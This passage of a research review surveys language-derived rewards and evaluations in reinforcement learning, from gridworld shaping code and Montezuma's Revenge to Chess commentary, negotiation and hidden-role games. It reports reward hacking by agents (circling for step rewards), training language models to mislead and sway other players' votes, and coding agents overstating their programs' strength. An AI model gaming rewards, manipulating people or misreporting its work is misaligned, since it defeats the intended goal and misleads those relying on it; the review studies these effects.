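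Wang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a reward-shaping function and trained an agent with it for 500 episodes. An automatic check then flagged possible reward hacking if the average shaped reward was above 0.5 but the agent succeeded less than 20 percent of the time. It flagged the added rewards as possibly too weak if the average was below 0.1 and the success rate was below 10 percent. The model could revise its function up to three times before a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes. On an 8-by-8 grid with a locked door, agents ended with a success rate of 2.3 percent without shaping, 58.3 percent with the first version of the function, and 97.6 percent with the revised version.

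### Naming the factors behind a final score

RUDDER learns from the agent's raw observations how to divide an episode's return among its steps. *Latent Reward* (Qu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) first asks a language model what matters in the task. GPT-4o reads a description of the task and of each number in the state. It writes several versions of a function φ that calculates a few relevant factors, such as a robot's height or stability, and then combines the versions into one. The program runs this function on random states and returns any error messages to the model.

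A small neural network f then learns how much reward each combination of factors should bring. It minimizes the average of

(R − Σ f(φ(s_t, a_t)))²

where R is the episode's final reward and the sum runs over all its steps. Suppose the factors are height and effort, and f simply gives each a weight. One episode has a total height of 10, a total effort of 4 and a final reward of 8. Another has totals of 6 and 1 and a final reward of 5.5. Weights of 1 for height and −0.5 for effort fit both. A single step with a height of 0.2 and an effort of 0.1 then earns 0.15. The language model therefore chooses the factors, and the agent's results determine their weights.

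For a simulated humanoid that had to stand up, the functions reduced 376 numbers to between five and six factors on average. These factors had an average correlation of 0.49 with the task's true step-by-step rewards, compared with 0.20 for the original numbers. Across several robot and multi-agent tasks, the method did better than other ways of dividing up the return, and sometimes better than training on the true step-by-step rewards. Testing the code was essential because, without it, at most 40 percent of the functions ran in any of the four tasks examined.

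Qu and colleagues created the final rewards by adding up step-by-step rewards hidden from the agent, so there was always a correct division to recover. A Chess result has no such division, so their method would have the same problem there as RUDDER.

### Events that a program can observe

In all the successful experiments, the text described things that a program could observe where and when they happened. LEARN counted actions, the narrated agents looked for buildings, and EAGER tracked which colored objects an agent moved. Code could check whether the agent in the locked-door task was carrying a key, and could read the humanoid's height. None of these observations required predicting how the episode would end. Most of the events also had a fairly stable value. For example, an agent that needs a key to open a door needs it in every episode.

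People have long written shaping rewards by hand for explicit, local events like these, and hand-written rewards often did about as well as rewards derived from language. They raised the success rate to 100 percent on the 8-by-8 grid with the locked door, and came close to narration in BuildMarines. The main benefit of using language was that people without programming skills, or a language model, could specify the reward. This weakens the claim that good shaping rewards are hard to write, but only for tasks with such events. A Chess commentator who writes that White has the initiative, or a language model that judges who is ahead in a negotiation, is estimating what will happen later.

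### Rewards for partial matches

Even when events are observable, language rewards can mistakenly credit an agent for doing only part of what the text describes. A network that compares behavior with an instruction usually gives a near match a fairly high score. An agent told to cut down a tree might then get some reward for cutting down something else, or for walking up to the tree.

Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2023), in *A Reminder of its Brittleness*, tested the effect of such errors in three rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*. They used PPO, a common policy-gradient method, both alone and with a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They rewarded some agents using a language network they had trained on 5,000 annotated clips, and gave others simulated language rewards so that they could control the errors exactly. In the table, a higher learning score means that an agent succeeded more often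 during training.

| Training method | Learning score | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | – | 0% |
| PPO, exact matches rewarded | 0.287 | 100% |
| PPO with exploration bonus | 0.550 | 100% |
| With exploration bonus, exact matches rewarded | 0.608 | 100% |
| With exploration bonus, partial matches also rewarded | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| With exploration bonus, partial matches rewarded in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |
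| With exploration bonus, trained language network | 0.069 | 16.7% |

Partial matches earned half as much as full ones but still badly harmed learning. In one room, the agent had to fetch a key and then return to a door near its starting point. When it could earn rewards for the instructions in any order, it kept collecting the reward for the last one, "walk left to the door", without having the key. Huang and colleagues explain the slower learning by showing that the pull toward a successful policy depends on how much more it earns than a partly successful one. If success earns 1 point and a partial match 0.5, the difference is half what it would be if partial matches earned nothing.

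The researchers describe language rewards as potential-based in their theory, but limited them to values between 0 and 1 in their experiments. The agents therefore never lost the reward they had gained for a partial match, so the results apply most directly to plain bonuses.

Exact rewards greatly helped PPO alone, which failed in every run without them. When PPO had the exploration bonus, their advantage was too small to be clear. Exact rewards can even discourage good solutions, like the one an agent with only the exploration bonus found in one room, where it could jump from a ledge instead of climbing down the ladder as instructed.

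Huang and colleagues attribute earlier successes with language rewards to weak baselines. Goyal's group did compare LEARN only with plain PPO. But Huang's group didn't repeat the LEARN experiments, in which plain PPO still completed hundreds of episodes on average. In the easiest of the three rooms Huang's group used, agents with language rewards learned faster than those with only the exploration bonus.

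An exploration bonus isn't always a stronger alternative. Wang and colleagues tried the same type of bonus on the 8-by-8 grid with the locked door, and agents succeeded 0.9 percent of the time at the best of three settings. Adding the bonus to the first version of the language model's reward cut the success rate from 58.3 to 0.1 percent.

### Where revising the code stops helping

The large gain on that grid was also unusual among the tasks Wang and colleagues tested. The table shows each method's average success rate in the last 100 training episodes, over ten runs.

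| Task | No shaping | First version of code | Revised code | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door, 8-by-8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Corridor with a key | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock a door, pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Avoid lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Search four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| Clear a blocked door, pick up a box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
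| Cross six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Many of the first reward functions failed in one of two ways. Some gave small rewards so often that they outweighed the real goal, which Wang and colleagues call reward flooding. One function gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, like the simulated cyclist. It succeeded about 5 percent of the time. Other functions contained errors about the environment, such as the wrong number for an action or a variable that didn't exist.

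On the 8-by-8 grid, the outcome depended almost entirely on which reward function the model happened to write. The standard deviation of success rates was 0.3 percentage points across ten agents trained with the same function, and 47.5 points across ten different functions. A second attempt at writing the function could therefore help a great deal even if the model learned nothing from the first.

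Wang and colleagues tested how much the automatic warnings contributed. When the model was given only the numerical results of its first attempt, its revisions reached 68.6 percent on the grid with the locked door and 11.5 percent in the corridor. A fixed list of common mistakes raised these figures to 87.6 and 70.7 percent. The figures were higher still with warnings about the specific problem, but this last difference could easily be due to chance.

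Revision also helped less when the model wrote the first version with the list of mistakes and full documentation. Under these conditions, Haiku's revisions raised success on the grid from 79.2 to 94.6 percent but lowered it in the corridor from 52.1 to 46.5 percent. Claude Opus 5's revisions raised success in the corridor from 84.2 to 99.9 percent. None of the six differences, one for each of three language models on two tasks, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With the same number of calls to Haiku, choosing the better of two functions and revising it without warnings worked about as well.

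In the tasks with the blocked door and the six rooms, almost no agent succeeded, so the training runs gave little evidence about how to improve the shaping code. In the lava and four-room tasks, the revised code improved on the first version, but agents still did better without any shaping.

The warnings did harm in Hopper, where a one-legged robot earns frequent rewards for moving forward and staying upright. Hopper has no defined point of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero however well the robot moved. The zero success rate and high reward together triggered a warning of reward hacking in every round, and the language model responded by removing useful parts of its function. The resulting agents scored an average of 525, while agents without shaping scored 882 after the same total number of episodes, partly because they used none of their episodes for test runs. Changing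 the check to follow trends in the reward stopped the false alarms, but the new agents scored only 472, with a somewhat shorter final training run. The original check had caught reward flooding by comparing the shaped reward with a separate record of success, which Hopper doesn't provide.

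## Language-derived evaluation in Chess, Go and other board games

The language rewards that helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* and BuildMarines described events a program could observe, such as a finished supply depot. People have written a great deal about Chess and Go, but much of it explains why a move is good, which a program can't observe directly from the board. To build a reward from such writing, a designer has to turn a writer's judgment of one position into numbers for positions the writer never saw.

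### What people write about board games

Writing about a board game offers a designer the rules, names for features of a position, general advice, and verdicts on particular moves.

Language models can turn a game's rules into working code. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had them program small games from written rules and a sample of random play. In Connect Four, tree search using such a program won 29 games to 1 against the same language model choosing moves itself.

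The written rules have to be complete, though. In a game on a 5-by-5 board, Aguilar Martín left out the material tiebreak for games that reached the move limit. The tiebreak decided only 2.5 percent of random games but about half the games between competent programs. The incomplete program matched the real game in every sampled position, but won only 40.4 percent of its games against a program with the full rules, compared with the 49.5 percent expected in an even match. A check of 20 random games has a 60 percent chance of missing the tiebreak (0.975 to the 20th power), and a check of 100 has an 8 percent chance. Showing the language model more examples of play didn't help, because it translated the rules it had and didn't infer the missing one.

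Even complete rules define only the final result, which the agent already receives as its reward. Names for features look more promising as a source of extra rewards. Ma and colleagues count more than 600 terms in Go, and a program can detect some of them exactly. An *atari*, for example, is a move that leaves an opposing group with only one adjacent empty point and threatens to capture the group on the next turn. The table shows how much the value of such a move can vary, using KataGo's average estimates for three sets of positions that the researchers selected for their contrast in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*.

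| Move | Chance of winning after the move | Chance after a good alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Atari that the opponent has to answer | 48.0% | 52.9% |
| The same move with one stone shifted, so that it is no longer atari | 4.6% | 48.6% |
| Atari that the opponent can ignore | 3.8% | 47.9% |

A fixed reward for atari would be the same for a move that keeps the game level and one that nearly loses it. Go players describe the difference with the word *sente*, which means that the opponent has to answer a move locally. But whether a move is sente depends on the value of the threatened stones and the opponent's options elsewhere on the board, so a program that could apply the word correctly would already have made most of the judgment the designer wanted from the text.

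The researchers tested a version of Ma and colleagues' smaller Go model that they had trained further on human comments, labels for terms and KataGo's estimates. They gave it 1,000 pairs of positions in which shifting one stone turned an atari into an ordinary move. The model labeled both positions correctly in 14.6 percent of pairs and called the move atari in both positions in 58.1 percent. The label was also correlated with a preference for the move. When the move wasn't atari, the model preferred it to the better alternative 90.8 percent of the time if it had mislabeled the move as atari, and 50 percent of the time otherwise. These figures cover only the roughly 10 percent of cases in which the model rated one move as winning and the other as losing, and they don't show that the label caused the preference.

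General advice is weak in a different way, because it applies almost everywhere. Ma and colleagues observe that phrases such as "establishing strong positional influence", which their model generated to explain some opening moves, are broadly valid but not very informative.

Expert reviews are more specific, but they still lack numbers. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) describes a collection of about 10,000 Go games in which stronger players comment on key moves, discussing direction of play, shape and the balance of territory. KataGo provided the chance of winning and expected score for these positions. A reviewer may write that Black has good shape on the left and a weak group on the right without indicating how many points each is worth or which matters more if White moves next, and an evaluation has to determine both.

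Commentators' vocabulary may add little for a strong program. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) shows that a Go network's internal activity can be used to predict whether a commentator would mention terms such as *ko* or *atari*, even when the network was trained by reinforcement learning.

### Verdicts on single moves

A comment such as "this loses a pawn for nothing" comes closest to a ready-made reward, because a person has already done the credit assignment. Kamlish, Bentata Chocron and McCarthy (2019) built a Chess program on this idea in *SentiMATE*. They point out that programs trained on results often label every position from a won game as good, even though an early position may have had nothing to do with the win. A commentator judges the move itself, so Kamlish et al. hoped to need far fewer examples.

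Kamlish and colleagues started with about 300,000 commented moves from an online chess forum. Most of the comments discussed plans or background without judging the move, and an existing filter left only about 1,000 usable ones. They therefore labeled 2,700 comments by hand and trained a new filter, which correctly classified 96.3 percent of the comments that judged the move and 84 percent of the others. After adding some data from six other websites and cleaning it further by hand, they had about 15,000 moves.

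A second network classified each comment as favorable or unfavorable. Ordinary sentiment models do badly at this because "an attack on the queen" sounds negative but is usually good for the attacker. The researchers trained their own model on 2,090 labeled comments, and it correctly classified 91.42 percent of another 233. It was less reliable with unusual words, rating "execrable play" as mild praise. If it was equally accurate on all 15,000 moves, it mislabeled about 1,300.

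A third network then learned to predict these labels from the board before and after the move, without the comment as input. A standard Chess search used the network's output, a score for how good a move is, as its evaluation.

SentiMATE won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. It struggled to deliver checkmate, so the researchers awarded each game to the side with the better Stockfish evaluation after 40 moves. It also beat a version of DeepChess, a program trained on more than a million moves from a database of games, when DeepChess looked only one move ahead. They played only two games, one with each color, because neither program varied its play.

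The comments contained some information about good moves, but 81 percent is a low score against random play. A random player constantly leaves pieces undefended, and a program that only captured them might do as well. Part of the problem may be that people comment on moves that people play, so the network would have seen few of the absurd legal moves it had to reject in every game. Kamlish and colleagues also didn't train the same network on game results, so we can't tell whether learning from comments is more efficient.

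### Textbooks and manuals

Textbooks are more carefully written than forum comments, but they are harder to connect to the board. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro (2023), in *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)*, collected 1,164 sentences from Edward Lasker's *Chess Strategy* and labeled whether each one discussed a move and, if so, whether it judged the move favorable. They scored models by F1, which is high only if a model finds most examples of a category and makes few false identifications. The best models scored 97 percent at recognizing sentences about moves but only 68 percent at recognizing whether the sentence judged the move favorable.

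One sentence in the book suggests that Black can defend with a knight and a bishop but doesn't specify the move. In another, Black's best reply depends on White first attacking with the queen. Even the human annotators had difficulty with some sentences when they couldn't see the board. Replacing the names of moves and players with placeholders made little difference to the models' scores on verdicts, which suggests the models relied on a sentence's tone rather than its Chess content.

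A single sentence can also praise one move and reject another, as when Lasker notes that White usually avoids playing the c-pawn at once and brings out a knight first. A follow-up paper, *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro, 2024), therefore attached each verdict to a player, a verb and a move, such as "White, play, c4". With 726 labeled sentences, this raised the F1 score from 55 to 62 percent compared with marking the move alone. But about 60 percent of the verdicts were positive, and the model largely failed to recognize the others. Balancing the training examples helped it recognize more of them but lowered its overall score to 55 percent.

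They also compared a tenth of the verdicts with Stockfish's predictions. For moves with a positive verdict, Stockfish rated a draw as the most likely result more often than a win. The verdicts could still be right, since a move that rescues a draw deserves praise. But a reward needs to distinguish that move from one that wins, and the label "good" doesn't. Neither textbook project used its verdicts to play a game.

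In 2012, S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay published a program that played *Civilization II*, a computer game about building an empire, with help from the game's manual. It extracted information from the manual and used it in a Monte Carlo tree search. Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro report a 33.9 percent improvement over an agent without the manual. The program could also learn from simulated play, so the manual didn't have to supply a complete evaluation.

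### Letting a language model write the evaluation

A language model that has read many such books can write an evaluation function as code. It must choose the weights that commentators leave out, and the program can test those choices by playing. *Strategist* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tried this in two games. In the card game GOPS, two players simultaneously bid cards from their hands to win prize cards. In *The Resistance: Avalon*, players with secret loyalties discuss and vote on teams for a series of quests, which the evil players try to sabotage.

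The language model first writes a Python function that estimates how well each player will do from a given state. One example for GOPS adds the value of the cards left in a player's hand to the points already won. Both quantities matter, but the function counts a ten in the hand the same as ten points won, even if only small prizes remain.

A tree search uses the function to choose moves in games of self-play. The program then looks for states where the function's estimate differed most from the search's estimate or the final result, and describes them to the language model in words. The model suggests improvements, such as a penalty for a certain situation, and these go into a queue. To decide which one to try next, the program picks the idea with the highest value of

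z + c√(ln N / n)

where z is the average improvement the idea has brought so far, n is how often the program has tried it, N is the number of trials of all ideas, and c controls how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and there have been 12 trials. An idea with an average gain of 0.3 after ten trials gets about 0.80, while one with a gain of 0.1 after two trials gets about 1.21, so the program tries the less familiar idea. The ten best functions play each other, and their average results become their scores.

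Light and colleagues call the search's estimated win rate a shaped reward signal because it is more informative than a win or loss. However, this signal goes to the language model that revises the function, and no agent receives a reward from language.

In Avalon, the language model writes a guide, which is a list of questions for the player to answer before speaking, such as which players seem evil and how to cast doubt on them. Revising the guides after simulated discussions worked better than revising them after criticism from a language model. Guides revised after play against a varied group of opponents scored 0.88, compared with 0.62 for guides revised after play against one fixed opponent and 0.37 for guides revised after criticism alone.

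In GOPS, with 40 functions from each method, Strategist's functions won by an average of 1.5 points. Functions from three simpler ways of choosing what to revise averaged between −0.54 and 0.09 points. The table shows Strategist's results in Avalon against other kinds of players. The two learning programs used neural networks to estimate values, one in the style of AlphaGo and the other based on DeepRole, an earlier Avalon program. ReAct and ReCon are methods of prompting a language model to think before it acts. Avalon is a team game, so the two win rates need not add up to 100 percent.

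| Opponent | Opponent's win rate | Strategist's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo-style learning | 30% | 38% |
| DeepRole-style learning | 33% | 44% |
| ReAct | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| ReCon | 38.9% | 61.1% |
| People | 36.7% | 33.3% |

The comparison with people covers only 30 games, each with one person and five copies of Strategist, so it can't show which was stronger. The participants rated Strategist better than people at concealing its role and worse at reasoning and cooperation.

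Strategist's lead over the learning programs is more relevant to shaping, but it comes after very little training. Each method had 160 games of self-play in Avalon and 320 in GOPS, and Strategist came out ahead in both. A neural network that starts from nothing can learn little from 160 games, while the language model already had some idea of what matters in a card game or a game of deception. The learning programs improved when Light and colleagues gave them more games. Strategist therefore shows that language can provide a useful early evaluation, but not that the advantage lasts.

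### Board games and the problem of checking a value

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, applied a similar idea to ten games, four of which they invented so that they couldn't be in the language model's training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the rules and five sample games and wrote a program for each game, and a tree search used that program to choose moves. In nine of the ten, the resulting players beat or matched Gemini choosing moves itself.

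Gemini could correct its code for the rules by comparing it with the sample games, since a move is either legal or not. It had no such check for its evaluation functions, because nobody knew the correct value of a position halfway through a game. Lehrach and colleagues therefore had it write several functions and used a tournament to choose the best.

These evaluations helped less than the code for the rules. The final players used them only in a generalized form of tic-tac-toe and in Bargaining, a negotiation game with hidden information. In Bargaining, the evaluation significantly improved play from one of the two seats. Lehrach and colleagues found that adding evaluations to other games neither helped nor hurt. Without an evaluation, the search estimated the value of a new position by playing ten random games from it, which may already be good enough in small games.

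Choosing evaluation functions by their results in play also protects against bad revisions. *Merge and Conquer* (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeatedly rewrite an evaluation function for the number puzzle *2048*, using records of ten games each time. The function improved at first and then quickly got worse. The researchers added a step every five rounds that returned to an earlier version, usually one with a high average score.

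Chess suits this approach because people have published numerical weights as well as advice. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, asked Claude Code and Codex to write complete Chess programs without giving them any Chess knowledge. The strongest of the 34 programs reached 1,900 to 2,100 Elo, the level of a good club player. The coding agents presumably learned both the evaluation terms and the search methods from text, but the experiment doesn't measure how much each contributed to the programs' strength.

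The agents were less reliable at judging their own work. They estimated their programs' strength from too few test games, played too fast, and the estimates were typically 200 to 1,100 Elo points too high. An agent that relies on such estimates may keep a harmful change or stop improving the program too soon.

Less familiar games have no such published weights. *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a language model to evaluate positions in words, using Breakthrough, a game in which players race pawns to the far side, on a 5-by-5 board. It trains an evaluator because most language models know little about this version of the game, which has up to about 100 million positions.

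### Reward, search or starting policy

The same evaluation could serve as a reward during training, guide search during play, or supply examples for an agent's initial policy. The evidence is strongest for search. SentiMATE, the *Civilization II* program, Strategist and the Chess programs written by coding agents all used knowledge from text to guide search. Search can work with a crude evaluation, as it did with fixed piece values in Chess.

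There is also good evidence that text is a useful starting point. Ma and colleagues' Go models needed training on written analyses before reinforcement learning could make them strong. But most of the Go text came from KataGo, and they didn't test the comments from other sources separately, so their results are only weak evidence about what models can learn from human commentary.

The case for language as a shaping reward in board games is much weaker. SentiMATE and Strategist didn't train an agent on such a reward, and the Go models' reward came from KataGo. The closest experiment is in Freeciv, where a language model's comparisons of positions were used as shaping potentials. The model had learned from replayed games instead of commentary, and it brought no clear advantage in full games.

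A designer could easily use one of Strategist's functions as a potential, since it already estimates how well each player will do. To find out whether this saves computation, researchers would have to compare it with plain self-play given the same total computation. The Kamlish, Light and Lehrach teams didn't run that comparison. Light and colleagues describe their budgets as equal, but they matched the number of games and capped the number of training updates, which leaves out the language model's computation. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) left the same gap in their tests outside board games. They had a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra read a game's source code and write policies that matched or beat reinforcement learning with much less experience. However, they measured experience in game steps rather than total computation.

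Writing the evaluation may be a small part of the total cost. Acher and Jézéquel estimate that a first version of a Chess program in a mainstream programming language cost about $2 to $30. The games and searches needed to choose among versions could cost much more, and so could training the language model, if the comparison counted a share of that training toward each game.

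## Dialogue games: from hidden roles to free conversation

Every game of Chess or Go ends with a result set by the rules, so researchers can test a doubtful evaluation by playing games with it. Conversations allow this kind of test to varying degrees. A program can calculate what each side gained from a negotiation. It can also determine which team won a hidden-role game such as Werewolf, and it has a record of who belonged to which team, which is what the players were trying to find out. But when two friends talk through a disagreement, no rule determines how well the conversation went.

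| Kind of dialogue | What the rules settle at the end | What a program can check along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Each side's payoff | The offers so far |
| Hidden-role game | The winning team | Votes, and whether a player's suspicions are correct |
| Free conversation | Nothing | Simple facts such as length, which are poor guides to quality |

### Credit for a single remark

Unlike a Chess move, which changes the board whatever the opponent thinks of it, a remark in a dialogue game affects the result only through the people who hear it. An accusation that Anna is a werewolf may win the game, or the other players may ignore it because they distrust the speaker. A player can also argue well and see the team lose because someone else votes carelessly. *Sotopia-RL* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) adds that a misleading claim can help a negotiator get a better deal, whereas a correct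 answer in mathematics usually requires correct steps.

A remark, like an opening move in a long game, has a small effect on the result, so a program needs many games to measure it. But the program may never produce the same sentence twice. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARIA* that a vocabulary of V words allows V^L utterances of length L. With 10,000 words, there are 10^40 possible strings of ten words, so nearly every remark in the training data occurs once and is credited based on a single game's result.

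### Negotiation

In the negotiation task *Deal or No Deal*, two players called Alice and Bob divide some books, hats and balls. Each values the items differently, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The payoff is easy to calculate, but a user may also want an agent that negotiates in a particular style. *Reward Design with Language Models* (Kwon, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an early use of a language model as a judge, asked GPT-3 whether Alice had negotiated in the style the user wanted. The prompt included three example negotiations, each with a yes-or-no verdict and a short explanation. Alice received a reward of 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". This reward replaced the payoff, so it wasn't strictly shaping.

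Agents trained this way matched the intended style 46 percent more accurately than agents whose reward came from a small classifier trained on the same three examples. Their accuracy was within 4 percent of that of agents rewarded using the exact definition of the style. In a pilot study, ten people chose a style and picked the examples themselves. They rated the resulting agents 3.72 out of 5 on average for matching that style, compared with 1.56 for agents trained for the opposite style.

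The negotiating styles GPT-3 judged were fairly easy to observe. Kwon and colleagues defined a stubborn negotiator as one who keeps repeating a proposal, and a competitive one as one who gets more points than Bob. A short program could check for either style, and they used this to measure GPT-3's accuracy. GPT-3 also gave only one verdict per negotiation, so Alice still had to learn which proposals had led to it.

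ARIA assigns credit to individual remarks without using a judge. It converts each remark into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups remarks with similar lists. "I'll concede first to encourage a compromise" and "By giving way now, I hope you will do the same" would fall into one group. If a conversation ends at turn T with reward R, a remark at turn t starts with a credit of

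γ^(T−t) × R

The program then averages this credit over all remarks in the same group that followed the same sequence of groups. Suppose an opening concession appears in 40 games and leads to a win in 60 percent of them, with no discounting. A single concession's credit would be 1 or 0, which is typically off by about 0.49, while the average over 40 games is typically off by about 0.08.

The program keeps splitting the remarks into smaller groups until ten further splits in a row would each change the average credit by less than 0.01. If a group contains remarks with different effects, averaging gives them the wrong credit. Yang and colleagues prove that this error stays small if all the remarks in a group have nearly the same consequences. Averaging must also help less as a conversation goes on, because longer sequences of remarks rarely repeat. With ten groups, there are 10,000 possible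 sequences of four remarks, and each round of training used only 1,000 games.

ARIA still worked well in short games. In one, players divided a sum of money that shrank with every round of bargaining. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, got more than its opponent in 29 percent of these games before training and 58 percent after three rounds of training. In a game about agreeing on a price, that rate rose from 38 to 49 percent. ARIA also beat stripped-down versions of the method, which suggests that the averaging mattered. In a game about identifying a city by asking questions, ARIA raised the rate of correct guesses from 13.5 to 36 percent. But a model with 1.5 billion parameters barely improved at either kind of bargaining. In the bargaining games, a win also meant only getting more than the opponent, so deals that were better for both players earned no credit.

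Like RUDDER, ARIA redistributes the task's own reward and needs no estimate of who is ahead, because each negotiation ends with an undisputed payoff.

### Hidden roles and the final result

Hidden-role games also have an undisputed result, but several players share responsibility for it. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first tested whether a player could learn from the result alone. In each of six games, they trained one player in different roles on both teams, while untrained language models played everyone else. The reward was 1 if the trained player's side won and 0 if it lost.

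| Game | Average reward in training | Reward at the end | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secret Hitler* | 0.61 | 0.63 | The highest average |
| *Avalon* | 0.25 | 0.39 | Began at 0.23 |
| Werewolf | – | 0.38 | Peaked at 0.88 |
| *One Night Werewolf* | 0.52 | Close to its starting value | No lasting gain |
| *Spyfall* | 0.40 | 0.50 | Mostly flat |
| *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong* | 0.48 | 0.50 | Peaked at 0.75 |

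Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on results alone doesn't reliably teach these games. They attribute this to a sparse reward that mixes up the effects of reasoning, persuasion and other players' decisions. Some of the instability may also be sampling noise. All but one of the peak and final values in the table are multiples of one eighth, rounded to two decimals, as they would be if each point averaged eight games. Chance would then typically shift a point by about 0.18, and the Werewolf peak of 0.88 would partly reflect luck because it is the highest of many such points.

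The researchers next trained separate models for four roles in Avalon, still on wins and losses alone. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Avalon's good team includes Merlin, who knows who the evil players are but has to hide it. If the good team completes its missions, the Assassin can still win for evil by naming Merlin. The Assassin's reward therefore depends heavily on inferring who Merlin is, and the game ends as soon as the Assassin names someone. This removes most of the delay before the reward and most of the other players' influence on it. In a standard five-player game, even a random guess among the three good players is right a third of the time, so the model would also have had early successes to learn from.

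The trained Assassin wrote less and less. It often agreed with the others during missions and votes, and focused on the final guess. The other three roles had to persuade, conceal or coordinate throughout the game, and their rewards remained much noisier.

### Rewards for reading and moving other players

The Assassin's success suggests rewarding such inferences directly. Zhang and colleagues gave models partial records of games and asked who was on which team. The program had the correct answers, so it could score each response immediately. Accuracy in Avalon rose from 0.55 to 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B and by smaller amounts for three other models. In Werewolf, all five models tested improved, and four more training runs with one of these tasks gained 14.8 to 35.7 percentage points.

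The models also became better at using new evidence. Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for identifying the wolves in Werewolf from about 0.42 to 0.53 when the model had seen one day of discussion, and from 0.34 to 0.75 when it had seen three. If the model had only learned a better answer format, its score would probably have improved by similar amounts in both cases.

Persuasion is harder to score because it depends on how others respond. In one task, the model spoke before a vote on whether to approve an Avalon team. The other players voted once without its message and again after reading it. The reward depended on whether the second vote went the way the model was supposed to steer it, and on how many votes moved that way. Comparing the two votes made it possible to reward the model for the effect of a single message, which is impossible in a live game with people. All five models improved,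 with gains of 10.6 to 21.3 percent in how often the vote went the intended way.

In a second task, the model played One Night Werewolf as the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and tries to protect it. The model chose an innocent player and earned reward when the others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The gains varied much more, from 2.1 percent for one model to 28.7 percent for another.

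Zhang and colleagues then combined the two skills in a reward for full games:

R = λ₁R_read + λ₂R_inf + λ₃R_aux − λ₄P_format − λ₅P_leak

R_read measures how well the player identifies hidden roles. In Werewolf, it is the F1 score for the player's list of suspects, so a player who names three people, including both wolves, gets 0.8. R_inf measures whether other players' decisions change as the speaker intended. On the village side, it rewards the speaker when others follow their lead and vote for a wolf. R_aux rewards events such as voting out an opponent. The last two terms penalize unreadable answers and revealing secret information against the rules, and the λs are weights.

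One model now controlled every player on a team, though each player still had only its own private information. The reward contained no separate term for winning, but the village's win rate rose from about 25 percent to nearly 100 percent in six-player Werewolf, and from about 10 percent to at least 95 percent in the nine-player version. In Avalon, the win rate rose from near zero to between 65 and 75 percent. The team from the nine-player version also won between 72 and 96 percent of its games against each of nine other language models.

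Persuasion can do harm when a player's suspicions are wrong. Before full-game training, the researchers prompted untrained models to state their suspicions, plan their influence, or do both. For Qwen3-4B in Werewolf, the village won 21 percent of games without such prompts, 12 percent when the model only planned its influence, and 34 percent when it also stated its suspicions.

### Was it the reward or the team?

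These results don't isolate the effect of intermediate rewards, because Zhang and colleagues also changed how many players they trained. The runs that rewarded only the game's result trained one player, while the successful full-game runs trained a whole team with a different reward. A single trained villager can still lose because its untrained teammates vote badly. The researchers mention that rewarding wins gave an unstable signal in preliminary runs of the full-game training, but they report no figures.

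Leaving the win out of the reward also makes less difference than it seems to. In Werewolf, the village wins by voting out the wolves, and R_aux rewards voting out opponents, so the team was still rewarded for much of what it had to do to win.

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) got much better results from wins and losses alone. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate turns from 292 games that stronger models had won, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for the final result and a penalty for unreadable answers. The table shows how often the model beat the larger Gemma-3-27B in the three hidden-role games used for training and in three others.

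| Stage of training | Games used in training | Other hidden-role games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |

The main version trained one player beside frozen copies of the imitation model. When He and colleagues instead trained the whole team, still on results alone, it won 80.3 percent of the games used in training. So training a whole team on results can work, at least in these games and from this starting point.

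The model also learned to identify hidden opponents without any reward for doing so. In the training games, the share of its side's votes that went to a hidden opponent rose from 63 percent after imitation to 82 percent after reinforcement learning. When the model played the hidden side, its gains didn't carry over to a new opponent. Averaged over all six games, its win rate in that role rose from 51.9 to 74.4 percent against Gemma but stayed at 37.5 percent against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had never played against in training.

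The two groups' results may differ for several reasons. He and colleagues' model already won more than half its games when reinforcement learning began. For each update, they also played 36 starting arrangements of seats and roles eight times each, for a total of 288 games, so the training could compare wins and losses from the same starting position. The training games also differed.

To find out what the intermediate rewards contribute, researchers would have to train the same team twice from the same starting model, once on game results alone and once with the rewards for reading and influence added. Neither group ran this comparison. The work by He and colleagues shows that such rewards aren't always necessary, though with them the main run might have needed fewer than its roughly 52,000 games.

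### Why these rewards are unlike a count of pieces

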